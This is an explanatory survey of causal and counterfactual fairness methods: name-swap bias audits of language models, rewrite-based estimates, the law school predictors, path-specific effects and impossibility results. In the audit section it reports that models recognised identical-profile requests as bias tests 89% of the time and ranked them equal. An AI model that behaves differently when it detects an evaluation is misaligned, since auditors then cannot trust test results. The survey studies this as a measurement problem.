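As with the decision tree that Themis tested, the net gap understates how many decisions changed. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers within 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%. The white-sounding name got the better answer in 953 of them and the black-sounding name in 443. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers within 3,643 pairs, about 15%. Race may not explain all of these differences, since two white-sounding names might also have received different answers.

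In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests. They put 40 names on each of 12 job applications, 12 credit files and 12 emergency-room cases, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black-sounding names received ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), at most a very small advantage.

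Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models ranked four copies of one profile equal every time when the copies differed only in having names from four racial groups, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A tie between otherwise identical applications is therefore weak evidence of how a model would rank real applicants, who are never identical. To get informative rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran also varied the quality of the profiles, balancing it across the groups. This disguised test showed no significant racial difference either, but candidates listed first gained 0.11 places.

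The result of a name swap also depends on what else changes with the name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They had five older models estimate a salary for each version in two roles, ordinary recruiter and senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the male and female versions also differed in wording. A man might be described as "decisive" and a woman as "empathetic".

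A follow-up experiment with 300 résumés and four of the models separated the effect of gender markers from the effect of wording. With the wording held fixed, a male name, title and pronouns raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate by 1.19% to 1.47% in three models and had no significant effect in the fourth. For the senior expert, only one model showed a significant effect, of 1.99%. The male-coded wording raised the estimate in every case, by 1.03% to 2.85%, so the original gap partly reflected the adjectives in the résumés as well as the name.

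Keita and colleagues also asked four models to identify the group in 504 of the versions. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but they recognised the white versions only 8% of the time and usually answered that they could not tell. Comparing black and white versions was therefore closer to comparing a black applicant with one of unknown race. Names can also suggest class, and Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design cannot separate race from a name's social and economic associations. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which swaps names drawn from a pool of 320 first names, treats its race and gender labels as shorthand for what the names signal.

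All three audits hold education and work history fixed, so they cannot measure disadvantages that reach the model through those features. A model that marks down every gap in employment will treat Emily and Ryan alike if both résumés have the same gap, even if women have more gaps than men. Names are also only one of many cues. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites findings that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone, and that a résumé's prose can reveal a person's identity after the name is removed.

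### When there is no column to flip

Changing a cue that runs through a whole text requires rewriting the text. An auditor could ask a language model to rewrite a cover letter as if a man had written it instead of a woman, and to change nothing else. But language models also make other changes, such as correcting spelling, so a better score for the new letter might have nothing to do with sex.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *reward models*, which score a language model's responses, often to guide its training. In one experiment, they added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel, an attribute that should not affect the score. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. This single rewrite makes it look as if the initial vowel had lowered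 the score by two points.

Their remedy is to rewrite the text a second time, back to the original value of the attribute, and compare the two rewrites with each other. The second rewrite of the film review started with a vowel again but had no typing errors, and it also scored −5.6. The estimated effect of the vowel is then zero. Let R be the score, y the original text, and Re(y, w) the result of rewriting y so that the attribute W equals w. For a text that starts with W = 1, the estimate is

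R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

For a text with W = 0, it is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Averaging over many texts gives the average effect of W on the score.

The method relies on two assumptions. One is that the score is a sum, g(W, Z) + h(ξ), where Z stands for aspects of the text that rewriting leaves alone, such as its topic, and ξ for aspects it may alter, such as spelling. If a text with W = 1 becomes one with ξ₁ after the first rewrite and ξ₂ after the second, the two comparisons are

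single rewrite: g(1, Z) − g(0, Z) + h(ξ) − h(ξ₁)

double rewrite: g(1, Z) − g(0, Z) + h(ξ₂) − h(ξ₁)

The effect of W is g(1, Z) − g(0, Z), and the rest of the measured difference is error. The other assumption is that rewriting has the same distribution of side effects in both directions. Then h(ξ₁) and h(ξ₂) are equal on average, so the error in the double-rewrite estimate averages to zero. The error in the single-rewrite estimate remains because it compares an original text with a rewritten one. As Reber and colleagues added more typing errors to the reviews that began with a vowel, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

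Reber and colleagues applied the method to attributes such as sentiment, length and helpfulness, but not to race or sex. For sex, the assumption that side effects cancel is doubtful. A language model might add words like "empathetic" when it turns a man's letter into a woman's, and words like "decisive" when it turns the letter back. These changes would not cancel, so a reward for decisiveness would look like an effect of sex. Keita and colleagues' results suggest that such words can matter as much as the name. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that no objective standard exists for a good rewrite, so someone has to read and judge the rewritten texts.

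Even a perfect rewrite of this kind only flips the attribute, so the man's version of a woman's letter would still include her two years away from work to raise a child.

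## Computing a counterfactual record from a known causal model

To find out whether she would still have had a two-year gap if she had been a man, an auditor needs an equation that relates sex to time away from work. If the auditor has correct equations for every feature downstream of sex, computing the counterfactual record is a mechanical procedure, which Pearl divides into three steps.

1. Abduction: use the record to update the probabilities of the background factors from P(u) to P(u | x, a).
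2. Action: replace the equation for A with A = a′.
3. Prediction: run the modified equations with the updated probabilities.

In Pearl's description, the first step explains the past in light of the evidence, the second bends the course of history just enough to make A equal a′, and the third predicts what follows. If the background factors can take only finitely many values, the three steps combine into one formula:

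P(X_{A←a′} = x′ | X = x, A = a) = Σ_u 1[X_{A←a′}(u) = x′] · P(u | x, a)

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the background factors u produce the features x′ after the intervention, and 0 otherwise. The probability of a counterfactual record is therefore the total probability of the background factors that lead to it. Without the action step, the procedure reduces to conditioning, as *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out. Without abduction, it gives the effect of an intervention on the whole population.

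A program carries out the prediction step in causal order, handling every cause before its effects. It copies each feature that is not downstream of A and recomputes the others from the new values of their causes and the person's own background factors. For the applicant with 13 years of schooling and an income of 32 thousand, it computes schooling first (15 years) and then income (39 thousand). If it computed income first, it would use the old 13 years of schooling and get 35 thousand. Setting A to its actual value is a good check on the code, since the result should be the original record.

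*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, stresses that this procedure defines what a counterfactual is in a structural causal model. The resulting record depends heavily on the details of the equations, including how the background factors enter them. If the equations are wrong, the program still returns a precise record, and the mistake can't be detected from the output.

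### Records that fit more than one person

The applicant's schooling and income determined U_E and U_I exactly. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) works through a similar case, in which abduction leaves only one possible value for each background factor, so the counterfactual is fully determined. Many records don't contain enough information to determine every background factor exactly.

Suppose X records whether an applicant has a degree. X is 1 when U is below 0.3 + 0.4A and 0 otherwise, with U uniform between 0 and 1. Then 30% of group 0 and 70% of group 1 have degrees. A member of group 0 without a degree has a U somewhere between 0.3 and 1. In group 1, this person would have had a degree if their U is below 0.7, which has probability

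(0.7 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) = 4/7

A member of group 0 with a degree has a U below 0.3. That is also below 0.7, so this person would certainly have had a degree in group 1 too.

The equation divides people into those who would get a degree in either group (U below 0.3), those who would get one only in group 1 (U from 0.3 to 0.7), and those who would not get one in either group. Among 100 members of group 0, about 40 are in the second category and 30 in the third, and all 70 have the same record. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) describes an example with the same structure, in which two mechanisms are consistent with the evidence and the answer is an average over both.

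Each of the 70 people has a definite counterfactual, but it can't be determined from their record. The procedure therefore returns a distribution over two records, one with a degree (probability 4/7) and one without (probability 3/7). Keeping only the more probable record would give every member of group 0 a degree in the counterfactual data, whereas only 70% of group 1 have one. Drawing records at random with these probabilities gives a degree to 40 of the 70 on average. With the other 30 members of group 0, who all have a degree in the counterfactual data, that makes 70%, the same as in group 1.

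When a record leaves several background factors undetermined, a program has to keep their joint distribution. Suppose a lender's file shows the applicant's group and income but not schooling. In group 0, an income of 32 thousand implies only that 2U_E + U_I = 3, so anyone with a high U_E must have a low U_I, even though the two are independent in the population. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) warns that conditioning on evidence normally destroys independence in this way.

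Every pair that satisfies the constraint gives a counterfactual income of 36 + 2U_E + U_I = 39 thousand, but schooling, 14 + U_E, remains uncertain. A program that drew the two factors separately might pick U_E = 2 and U_I = 3, but someone with those values actually earned 36 thousand. One remedy is a *twin network*, a larger model that contains both the actual and counterfactual features and connects them to the same background factors. Standard probabilistic inference can then handle both sets of features at once.

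### The law school data and three levels of assumption

The Law School Admission Council surveyed 21,790 law students at 163 schools, recording each one's race, sex, entrance exam score (LSAT), earlier grade-point average (GPA) and first-year average grade (FYA). Kusner and colleagues used these data to build the two unfair models, Full and Unaware, and predictors intended to be counterfactually fair. They distinguished three levels of assumption that such a predictor can rest on.

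Level 1 uses only recorded features that are not downstream of the sensitive attributes. The modeller must know which features these are but needs no equations. For the law students, no features are left to predict from, because Kusner and colleagues treat both LSAT and GPA as downstream.

Level 2 postulates an unrecorded variable that influences the recorded ones, with some randomness. For the law students, this variable is knowledge, K:

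K ~ Normal(0, 1)

GPA ~ Normal(b_G + w_G K + r_G R + s_G S, σ_G)

LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b_L + w_L K + r_L R + s_L S))

FYA ~ Normal(w_F K + r_F R + s_F S, 1)

R is race, S is sex, and the small letters are coefficients that a program estimates from the data. Abduction gives a distribution of K for each student. The training algorithm draws several values from this distribution, copies the student's row once for each value, and fits a predictor of FYA that takes only K as input. For a new student, the method averages the predictions over the possible values of K. Kusner and colleagues call this predictor Fair K.

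K is independent of race by assumption, so the model treats any average difference in scores between races as an effect of race. Calling the variable "knowledge" does not support that assumption. In a second study, which covered 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014, Kusner and colleagues used a similar variable called "criminality". They said they did not claim a solid theoretical basis for the model.

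Level 3 makes the equations deterministic by giving each feature its own error term:

GPA = b_G + r_G R + s_G S + ε_G

LSAT = b_L + r_L R + s_L S + ε_L

To build the Fair Add predictor, the modeller predicts each score from race and sex, subtracts the prediction from the actual score, and uses the two remainders to predict FYA. The remainders may be correlated with each other but must be independent of race and sex.

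Kusner and colleagues trained all four predictors on 80% of the students and tested them on the rest.

| Predictor | Inputs | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, GPA, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT, GPA | 0.894 |
| Fair K | K, inferred from the record | 0.929 |
| Fair Add | ε_G and ε_L | 0.918 |

Fair Add's error is about 5% higher than Full's, and Fair K's is about 6% higher. Fair Add is more accurate than Fair K because it keeps everything in the two scores that race and sex do not explain, whereas K captures only what the scores have in common. Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex also influence first-year grades. If so, the comparison somewhat disadvantages both fair models, because Full gets some of its accuracy by predicting that influence.

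Fair Add's extra accuracy depends on a strong assumption. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, work out a student's counterfactual GPA under the Level 3 equations. If race changes from R to R′ and sex stays the same, it is

GPA + r_G(R′ − R)

The error term cancels out, so changing race would raise or lower every student's GPA by the same amount, whatever their school or family.

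A less obvious difficulty with Level 2 is that a predictor meant to depend only on U can still depend on group, as the degree example shows. An employer cannot see U, so it reports the average of U given the record. For a graduate in group 0, U lies between 0 and 0.3, so the average is 0.15. For a graduate in group 1, U lies between 0 and 0.7, so the average is 0.35. A graduate in group 0 would still have graduated had they been in group 1, but their reported score would have risen from 0.15 to 0.35.

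Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred distribution of U depends on A, but reply that this is a difference between people, since U does not change within one person. That is true of U, but the employer acts on the reported score, which would have changed. Fair K has the same weakness, though two exam results should narrow down K better than one yes-or-no entry narrows down U. Fair Add avoids the problem because race, sex and the two scores determine the error terms exactly.

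In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) interpret Level 2 differently. They assume that a student's record reveals ability exactly, but they treat other influences, such as a distracting neighbour during homework, as luck that can differ in the counterfactual. They keep the student's ability, change the group and draw new coursework results from the distribution for that group and ability. This again produces a distribution of records, but the records vary because of luck rather than uncertainty about the student.

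Under this interpretation, Generali Lince and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity at each level of ability, which means that among equally able students, predictions must have the same distribution in every group. This is much easier to check than a statement about individual counterfactuals. But the auditor needs a formula that recovers ability from the record, and they assume that one is available.

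Kusner and colleagues tested Full and Unaware on counterfactual students generated from their own Level 2 model. They anticipate the objection that their approach "obviously" does better in a world that obeys their assumptions. They reply that researchers usually assess causal methods in simulations where the algorithm can represent the true model. Such a test shows how an algorithm performs with limited data, and they regard checking the causal model as a separate task.

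This defence is reasonable for the experiment as a test of an algorithm, but it gives a law school little reason to believe that Fair K would treat its actual applicants fairly. The prediction errors come from real grades, but the evidence about fairness comes from the assumed model, and Kusner and colleagues say that data cannot in general confirm the equations of such a model.

### Training on counterfactual records

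Zuo and colleagues use counterfactual records as inputs to the predictor. They combine a person's actual and counterfactual features with a *symmetric function*, one that gives the same result regardless of the order of its inputs, such as an average. For our applicant, the average is 14 years of schooling and an income of 35.5 thousand, whichever record is the actual one. Any predictor that takes only this average and the background factors as input is therefore counterfactually fair.

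If the equations are exact, the average is a function of the background factors and adds no information beyond them, but it may still help a simple predictor. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* compares linear predictors on artificial data from a nonlinear causal model. The mean squared error was 1.112 with the background factors as input and 0.832 with averaged features. On the law school data, the two errors were almost the same (0.829 and 0.827), compared with 0.758 for an unfair predictor.

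Zuo and colleagues ran their law school experiments with equations that neural networks had learned from the data. When nothing was done to make the predictions fair, changing a student's sex changed the predicted grade by about 0.13 on average. Their method reduced this to 0.066 under one causal model but only to 0.108 under another, although according to their theorem it should be zero. This is probably because real students' scores do not satisfy the learned equations exactly, so the average depends slightly on which record is the actual one.

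Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, average the predictions instead of the features. Let φ be an existing predictor and p(a) the share of the population in group a. The new prediction is

p(a) φ(x, a) + p(a′) φ(x_{a′}, a′)

where x_{a′} stands for the person's counterfactual features. The formula uses the same two predictions, with the same weights, for a person and for their counterfactual, so both get the same result. A company could apply it to an unfair model without retraining the model, provided the counterfactual records are correct. If the records are off by at most ε, and φ changes by at most L for each unit of change in the features, the remaining average unfairness is at most Lε.

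Zhou and colleagues also prove that no counterfactually fair predictor is more accurate than this one when φ is the best unconstrained predictor. The proof assumes that A is independent of U and that each record fits only one value of U, which rules out cases like the degree example. Write μ₀ and μ₁ for the average outcomes in groups 0 and 1 among people with the same background factors u. A fair predictor has to give all these people the same number, c. Compared with predicting μ₀ for one group and μ₁ for the other, this adds

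p(0)(μ₀ − c)² + p(1)(μ₁ − c)²

to the expected squared error. The best choice of c is the weighted average p(0)μ₀ + p(1)μ₁, which leaves an unavoidable cost of

p(0)p(1)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

Averaging this over u gives the accuracy that any counterfactually fair predictor must lose. For yes-or-no outcomes and a logarithmic error measure, the lost accuracy is I(A; Y | U), the information A provides about the outcome Y once U is known. In both cases, a counterfactually fair predictor can avoid losing accuracy only if learning A would not change a prediction already based on U.

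Suppose a lender wants to predict next year's income, and the best guess is this year's income. For people with our applicant's background factors, this year's income is 32 thousand in group 0 and 39 thousand in group 1. If the groups are the same size, the most accurate fair prediction is 35.5 thousand, and the added squared error is 3.5² = 12.25. If group 0 makes up 80% of the population, the prediction falls to 33.4 thousand and the added squared error to 7.84. That prediction is 1.4 thousand too high for members of group 0 and 5.6 thousand too low for members of group 1, so the smaller group gets the larger error.

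Engineers can also add counterfactual records to the training data. Each counterfactual copy needs an outcome, and Zhou and colleagues use the person's actual one. For any given u, the examples with A = 0 then include real members of group 0, with average outcome μ₀, and copies of members of group 1, with average outcome μ₁. These occur in the proportions p(0) and p(1), so the model learns the same weighted average as before. Unlike training on flipped copies, this also removes the influence A has on the prediction through downstream features.

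If each copy instead has the outcome that the causal model predicts for the other group, a perfectly trained model learns μ₀ for one record and μ₁ for the other, and is as unfair as it would be without the copies. Zuo and colleagues tested such a method in their law school experiments. Changing a student's sex then changed the predicted grade by 0.234 under one causal model and 0.176 under the other, in both cases more than when nothing was done to make the predictions fair.

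*FairPFN* (2025) trains a neural network on many artificial datasets generated from invented causal models, so the sensitive attribute's effects are known exactly. The network learns to remove those effects and can then be applied to real datasets without a causal model of them. Whether this works depends on how closely the invented models resemble the process that produced the real data.

Anderson and colleagues had no equations either. A language model wrote the records for their steering experiments, and they checked those records against a causal structure that an algorithm had estimated from the data. They rejected 32% of the records in a medical dataset and 23% in a criminal justice dataset. Some of those rejections may be mistakes, because the algorithm assumes linear relationships and no unrecorded common causes.

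### Fair prediction intervals

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* uses counterfactual records to adjust the uncertainty estimates for a model's predictions. *Conformal prediction* turns a single prediction into a set of plausible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In its simplest form, it measures how far the model's predictions were from the true outcomes in past cases and finds a distance that about 90% of those errors fall within. For a new case, the set contains every outcome within that distance of the prediction.

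Suppose the cut-off is 5 thousand, and the model predicts an income of 32 thousand for our applicant and 39 thousand for the counterfactual. The ordinary intervals are 27 to 37 and 34 to 44. The fair version replaces the distance from one prediction with the average distance from both:

(|y − 32| + |y − 39|) / 2

With the same cut-off, the interval is 30.5 to 40.5 for both the applicant and the counterfactual. In practice, the method also calculates a new cut-off from the averaged distances, so that the interval still has a 90% probability of containing the true outcome.

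On the law school data, with race as the sensitive attribute, the ordinary intervals for a student and their counterfactual overlapped on average across about 60% of their combined range. The fair intervals were identical for the two, but their average length rose from 2.85 to 3.11. Adding random errors to the background factors before computing the counterfactuals reduced this overlap to 96% to 97%. The method does not change the underlying predictions, which still differed by an average of 0.72 between a student and their counterfactual. A school that ranked applicants by predicted grade alone would therefore be using the original unfair model.

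## Which downstream features should change

A lender accused of favouring group 1 might admit that employers pay that group more for the same schooling, but insist that it is fair to reward schooling. On this view, our applicant's proper counterpart still has 13 years of schooling but earns what group 1 earns with that much schooling. A flipped record leaves income unchanged and a full counterfactual record changes schooling too, so neither describes this person.

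A *path-specific counterfactual* changes the attribute along some causal paths and keeps its actual value along the others. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives a general procedure for computing one. A program first runs the equations with the actual attribute and stores every value. It then sets A to a′ and runs them again in causal order with the same background factors. In this second run, each equation uses a cause's new value if the arrow from that cause lies on a chosen path, and its stored value otherwise.

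The applicant has 13 years of schooling, an income of 32 thousand, and two background factors that both equal 1. If we open only the direct path from A to income, schooling stays at 13 and income becomes 5 + 26 + 3 + 1 = 35 thousand. If we open only the paths through schooling, schooling rises to 15 but the income equation still uses A = 0, so income becomes 5 + 30 + 0 + 1 = 36 thousand.

| Paths opened | E | I | Score 2E + I |
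|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 32 | 58 |
| Direct path to income | 13 | 35 | 61 |
| Paths through schooling | 15 | 36 | 66 |
| All | 15 | 39 | 69 |

If the lender approves scores of 65 or more, the applicant gets the loan only when the change in group membership is allowed to affect the score through schooling. Two people who agree on every equation can therefore disagree about whether group membership caused the denial. Someone who thinks schooling is a fair basis for lending will conclude that it did not, and someone who thinks schooling is an unfair basis will conclude that it did.

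The separate changes in income, 3 and 4 thousand, add up to the full change of 7 thousand because no equation contains an interaction. Suppose instead that each year of schooling beyond 12 paid an extra thousand in group 1. Opening either route alone would then raise income by 4 thousand, but opening both would raise it by 10 thousand. The extra 2 thousand appears only when both routes are open. Nabi and Shpitser use the standard definitions, which count it as part of the indirect effect.

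### The Berkeley admissions case

The textbook example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) uses a dataset of 4,526 applicants, in which the university admitted 45.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants. Adjusted for department, women's admission rate was slightly higher than men's.

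In an invented example, a woman applied to a department that admits 20% of applicants, but as a man she would have applied to one that admits 60%. A full counterfactual changes the department and raises her chance of admission from 20% to 60%, so the process looks unfair to her. If a path-specific counterfactual keeps her choice of department, her chance stays at 20%.

Kusner and colleagues leave the applicant's choice of department unchanged in the counterfactual. They regard the choice as under the applicant's control, and say that free will overrides any cultural conditions behind the difference between men's and women's choices. A critic who thinks that schools steered girls away from the less selective subjects would change the department and reach the opposite conclusion from the same data and graph.

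To express such judgments, Kusner and colleagues modify their definition of counterfactual fairness. Let X_F be the features that lie on no unfair path, and x_F their actual values. The requirement becomes

P(Ŷ_{A←a, X_F←x_F}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′, X_F←x_F}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

In the Berkeley case, if only the direct influence of sex on admission is unfair, X_F contains the department, and a predictor may use it freely. If every feature lies on an unfair path, X_F is empty and the definition reduces to the original one.

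This version sorts features rather than paths, which limits what it can express. Suppose we consider the paths through schooling unfair but A's direct influence on income fair. Schooling and income both lie on an unfair path, so the definition recomputes both with A = 1, and income becomes 39 thousand instead of 36. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) avoids this by choosing which arrows carry the counterfactual value. *PC-Fairness* (2019) lets the user choose both the paths and the facts about the person to condition on. Earlier causal criteria are then special cases. For example, choosing all paths and the whole record gives counterfactual fairness.

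### Resolving variables and proxies

Judging every path is tedious when a record has dozens of features. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues propose labelling features instead in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017). A *resolving variable* is a feature that A influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory, such as choice of department. A prediction exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if some path from A reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. If schooling is resolving but income is not, the lender's score exhibits unresolved discrimination because one path from A reaches it through income without passing through schooling.

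Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptic's viewpoint, because every path is suspect until someone justifies it. Under their benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a *proxy*. They use the word more narrowly than usual, to mean a feature influenced by A, such as a name or the language spoken at home, that we have decided should not affect the prediction. The choice of viewpoint matters most for unlabelled features. If income is unlabelled, for example, a lender's use of it is suspect under the sceptic's viewpoint but acceptable under the benevolent one.

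A predictor R is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy P to different values leaves the distribution of R unchanged:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

In a linear example, let P = αA + N_P and X = γA + βP + N_X, where N_P and N_X are background factors, and let R = λ_P P + λ_X X. Setting P to p gives

R = (λ_P + λ_X β)p + λ_X(γA + N_X)

The proxy has no effect if λ_P = −λ_X β, which makes the predictor λ_X(X − βP). This predictor subtracts the proxy's contribution to X but keeps A's direct influence on X, so the two groups can still receive different average scores.

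Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that data alone cannot generally reveal unresolved discrimination, even when everyone agrees on the labels. Their proof uses two causal graphs that can produce identical data, although the most accurate predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination in only one of them.

### Correcting only the unfair paths

Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect of the sensitive attribute along disallowed paths, which they think depend on the setting. A strength test may be a fair reason for a construction firm to hire fewer women, but not for an accounting firm. Their method fits a model to the data while limiting the unfair effect:

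maximise L(D; α) subject to ε₁ ≤ g(D) ≤ ε₂

L is the likelihood of the data D under parameters α, g(D) is the estimated unfair effect, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the limits on the effect the modeller will tolerate. The fitted model describes a "fair world", but actual applicants come from the unfair one. Nabi and Shpitser therefore average over the features whose equations the constraint may have altered, instead of entering the applicant's own values for them.

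They tried this on records of American defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. For illustration, they treated race's influence through prior convictions as fair and its direct influence as unfair. Anyone who thinks that the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct would reject the assumption that the influence through prior convictions is fair. In the unconstrained model, changing race from white to black along the direct path multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Restricting this factor to between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while dropping race from the model lowered it to 64.0%. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) takes the same view of discrimination and minimises prediction error while limiting the unfair effect.

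Chiappa and Gillam object that averaging discards individual differences. If A's influence on both schooling and income were unfair, averaging would give everyone in group 0 the same prediction. They instead infer the person's background factors, rerun the equations with A set to a baseline value along the unfair paths, and give the corrected features to the predictor. If group 1 were the baseline and only the direct path from A to income were unfair, the lender would score our applicant on 13 years of schooling and an income of 35 thousand.

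Correcting a feature also changes the features that depend on it. Suppose A unfairly raises a feature M by θ, and each unit of M raises another feature L by κ. The corrected values are M − θ and L − κθ. The correction to L removes only the effect of the unfair change in M and leaves any direct effect of A on L in place.

Both pairs of researchers used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They treated the direct influence of sex and its influence through marital status as unfair. Nabi and Shpitser's constraint reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. Chiappa and Gillam's predictions were 80.2% accurate after 8,000 training steps but 74.0% accurate after 20,000, no better than a trivial classifier. The decline came with a penalty that pushes the distributions of inferred background factors for men and women closer together. They added it because errors in the fitted equations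 end up in those factors, which then differ between men and women and bring the unfair influence back. However, the penalty can also erase useful information.

Chiappa and Gillam keep more information than Nabi and Shpitser because they assume more. They need a person's background factors to correct that person's income, while Nabi and Shpitser need only an average effect. Nabi and Shpitser defend averaging by arguing that there is no unique way to say what a person's features would have been in the fair world, which is true unless one accepts equations like Chiappa and Gillam's.

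*A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) points out that some features treated as the applicant's are decisions by the lender. Loan datasets usually list the loan's amount, duration and interest rate alongside the applicant's salary and savings. If a bank gave women worse terms, and those terms made repayment harder, an auditor who held the terms fixed would miss the discrimination. Majumdar and colleagues instead hold the applicant's own features fixed, change sex only along its direct path to the loan terms, and estimate how the new terms would have affected repayment.

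### Why experiments may not be enough

Suppose an auditor accepts that a lender rewards a degree directly, but objects to the advantage a degree brings by leading to a better job. The graph has the arrows A → degree, degree → job, job → loan and degree → loan, where A is the sensitive attribute. To compute the counterfactual decision, the auditor needs the applicant's actual degree status for the arrow from degree to loan, and their counterfactual degree status for the arrow from degree to job.

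In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005), Avin, Shpitser and Pearl call a variable in this position a *recanting witness*, after a witness who changes their story. They prove that when a graph contains one, no set of experiments can determine the path-specific effect in general. This four-variable graph, which they call the kite, is the smallest with this problem.

Their proof compares two models. Adapted to degrees, each has three equally common types of people:

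| Type | Model 1: degree in group 0 / group 1 | Model 2: degree in group 0 / group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no / yes | yes / yes |
| 2 | yes / no | yes / no |
| 3 | yes / no | no / no |

In both models, two thirds of people would have degrees if assigned to group 0 and one third if assigned to group 1, so an experiment would produce the same rates. Suppose that everyone with a degree gets a good job and nobody else does, and that the lender approves anyone with a degree or a good job and tosses a coin for the rest. The auditor gives each person the degree status they would have in one group and the job they would have in the other. In model 1, everyone has a degree in exactly one group, so the lender approves everyone. In model 2, people of type 3 have neither a degree nor a good job in either group, so the lender refuses half of them, or a sixth of the population. Someone would have to observe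 the same person in both groups to tell the models apart.

Linear models are an exception, as Avin and colleagues note. In the applicant example, we can let schooling affect the score through income but not directly, which gives 26 + 36 = 62. The schooling equation specifies the same two-year change for everyone, so both values of schooling are known. Without such an equation, the auditor can still compute an effect that has no recanting witness, provided the features share no unrecorded causes. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains the no-recanting-witness condition as a requirement that each arrow leaving A carry a single value of the attribute.

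Unrecorded causes create a further difficulty. Shpitser (2012) illustrates it in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* with a hallway light that either of two switches can turn on. Alice sees the light come on, knows that she didn't touch her switch, and concludes that Uma used the other one. Similarly, if an unrecorded talent influences both the choice of department and admission, men and women in the same department may differ in talent on average. A comparison within departments can then show a direct effect of sex where none exists. When an unfair effect is not identifiable, Nabi and Shpitser recommend measuring the missing cause or finding bounds on the effect. They reject deleting arrows until the effect can be computed, which they call "redefining success".

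### A theorem against causally fair policies

Nilforoshan and colleagues question whether decision-makers should want policies that meet these criteria at all. In their main example, a college can admit a fixed share of applicants and sees only each applicant's race and test score. The value of admitting an applicant with record x is

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ · 1[target group]

The last term adds λ for members of an underrepresented group. People who care more about diversity choose a larger λ, which is never negative. The theorem covers any set of such preferences as long as the people who hold them agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group.

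They prove that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness, is *strongly Pareto dominated*. This means the college could adopt another policy, within the same limit on places, that is strictly better under every preference in the set. The same holds for two criteria that compare applicants by how they would fare if admitted or rejected. One, counterfactual equalized odds, requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and among those who would not.

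The theorem requires that each group be able to contain applicants worth admitting, and that values of u be spread out smoothly rather than bunched at particular numbers. For path-specific fairness, it also requires that the values a person would have in each group have a smooth joint distribution. "Almost every" allows exceptions, but they are as rare as a randomly thrown dart landing exactly on a given line.

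The reason is roughly that an undominated policy must admit everyone above some cut-off in each group. A fairness criterion links the groups' cut-offs, and the number of places then determines them. If the criterion also sets a condition for other applicants, the cut-offs can't be adjusted to meet it, so the policy would satisfy it only by coincidence.

A second theorem shows how restrictive counterfactual fairness can be. Take the earlier example in which 30% of group 0 and 70% of group 1 have degrees. Let p₀ and q₀ be an employer's probability of hiring someone from group 0 with and without a degree, and p₁ and q₁ the same for group 1. Each person's probability has to equal the average over their possible counterfactual records:

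p₀ = p₁

q₀ = (4/7)p₁ + (3/7)q₁

p₁ = (3/7)p₀ + (4/7)q₀

q₁ = q₀

Substituting the first equation into the third gives q₀ = p₁, so all four probabilities are equal and the employer has to ignore degrees. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a person could have had any record in the other group that matches their own on the features A does not influence, then a fair policy can depend only on those features. The college records no such features, so it must admit everyone with the same probability. If it also recorded age, and race had no influence on age, it could select by age but not by test score.

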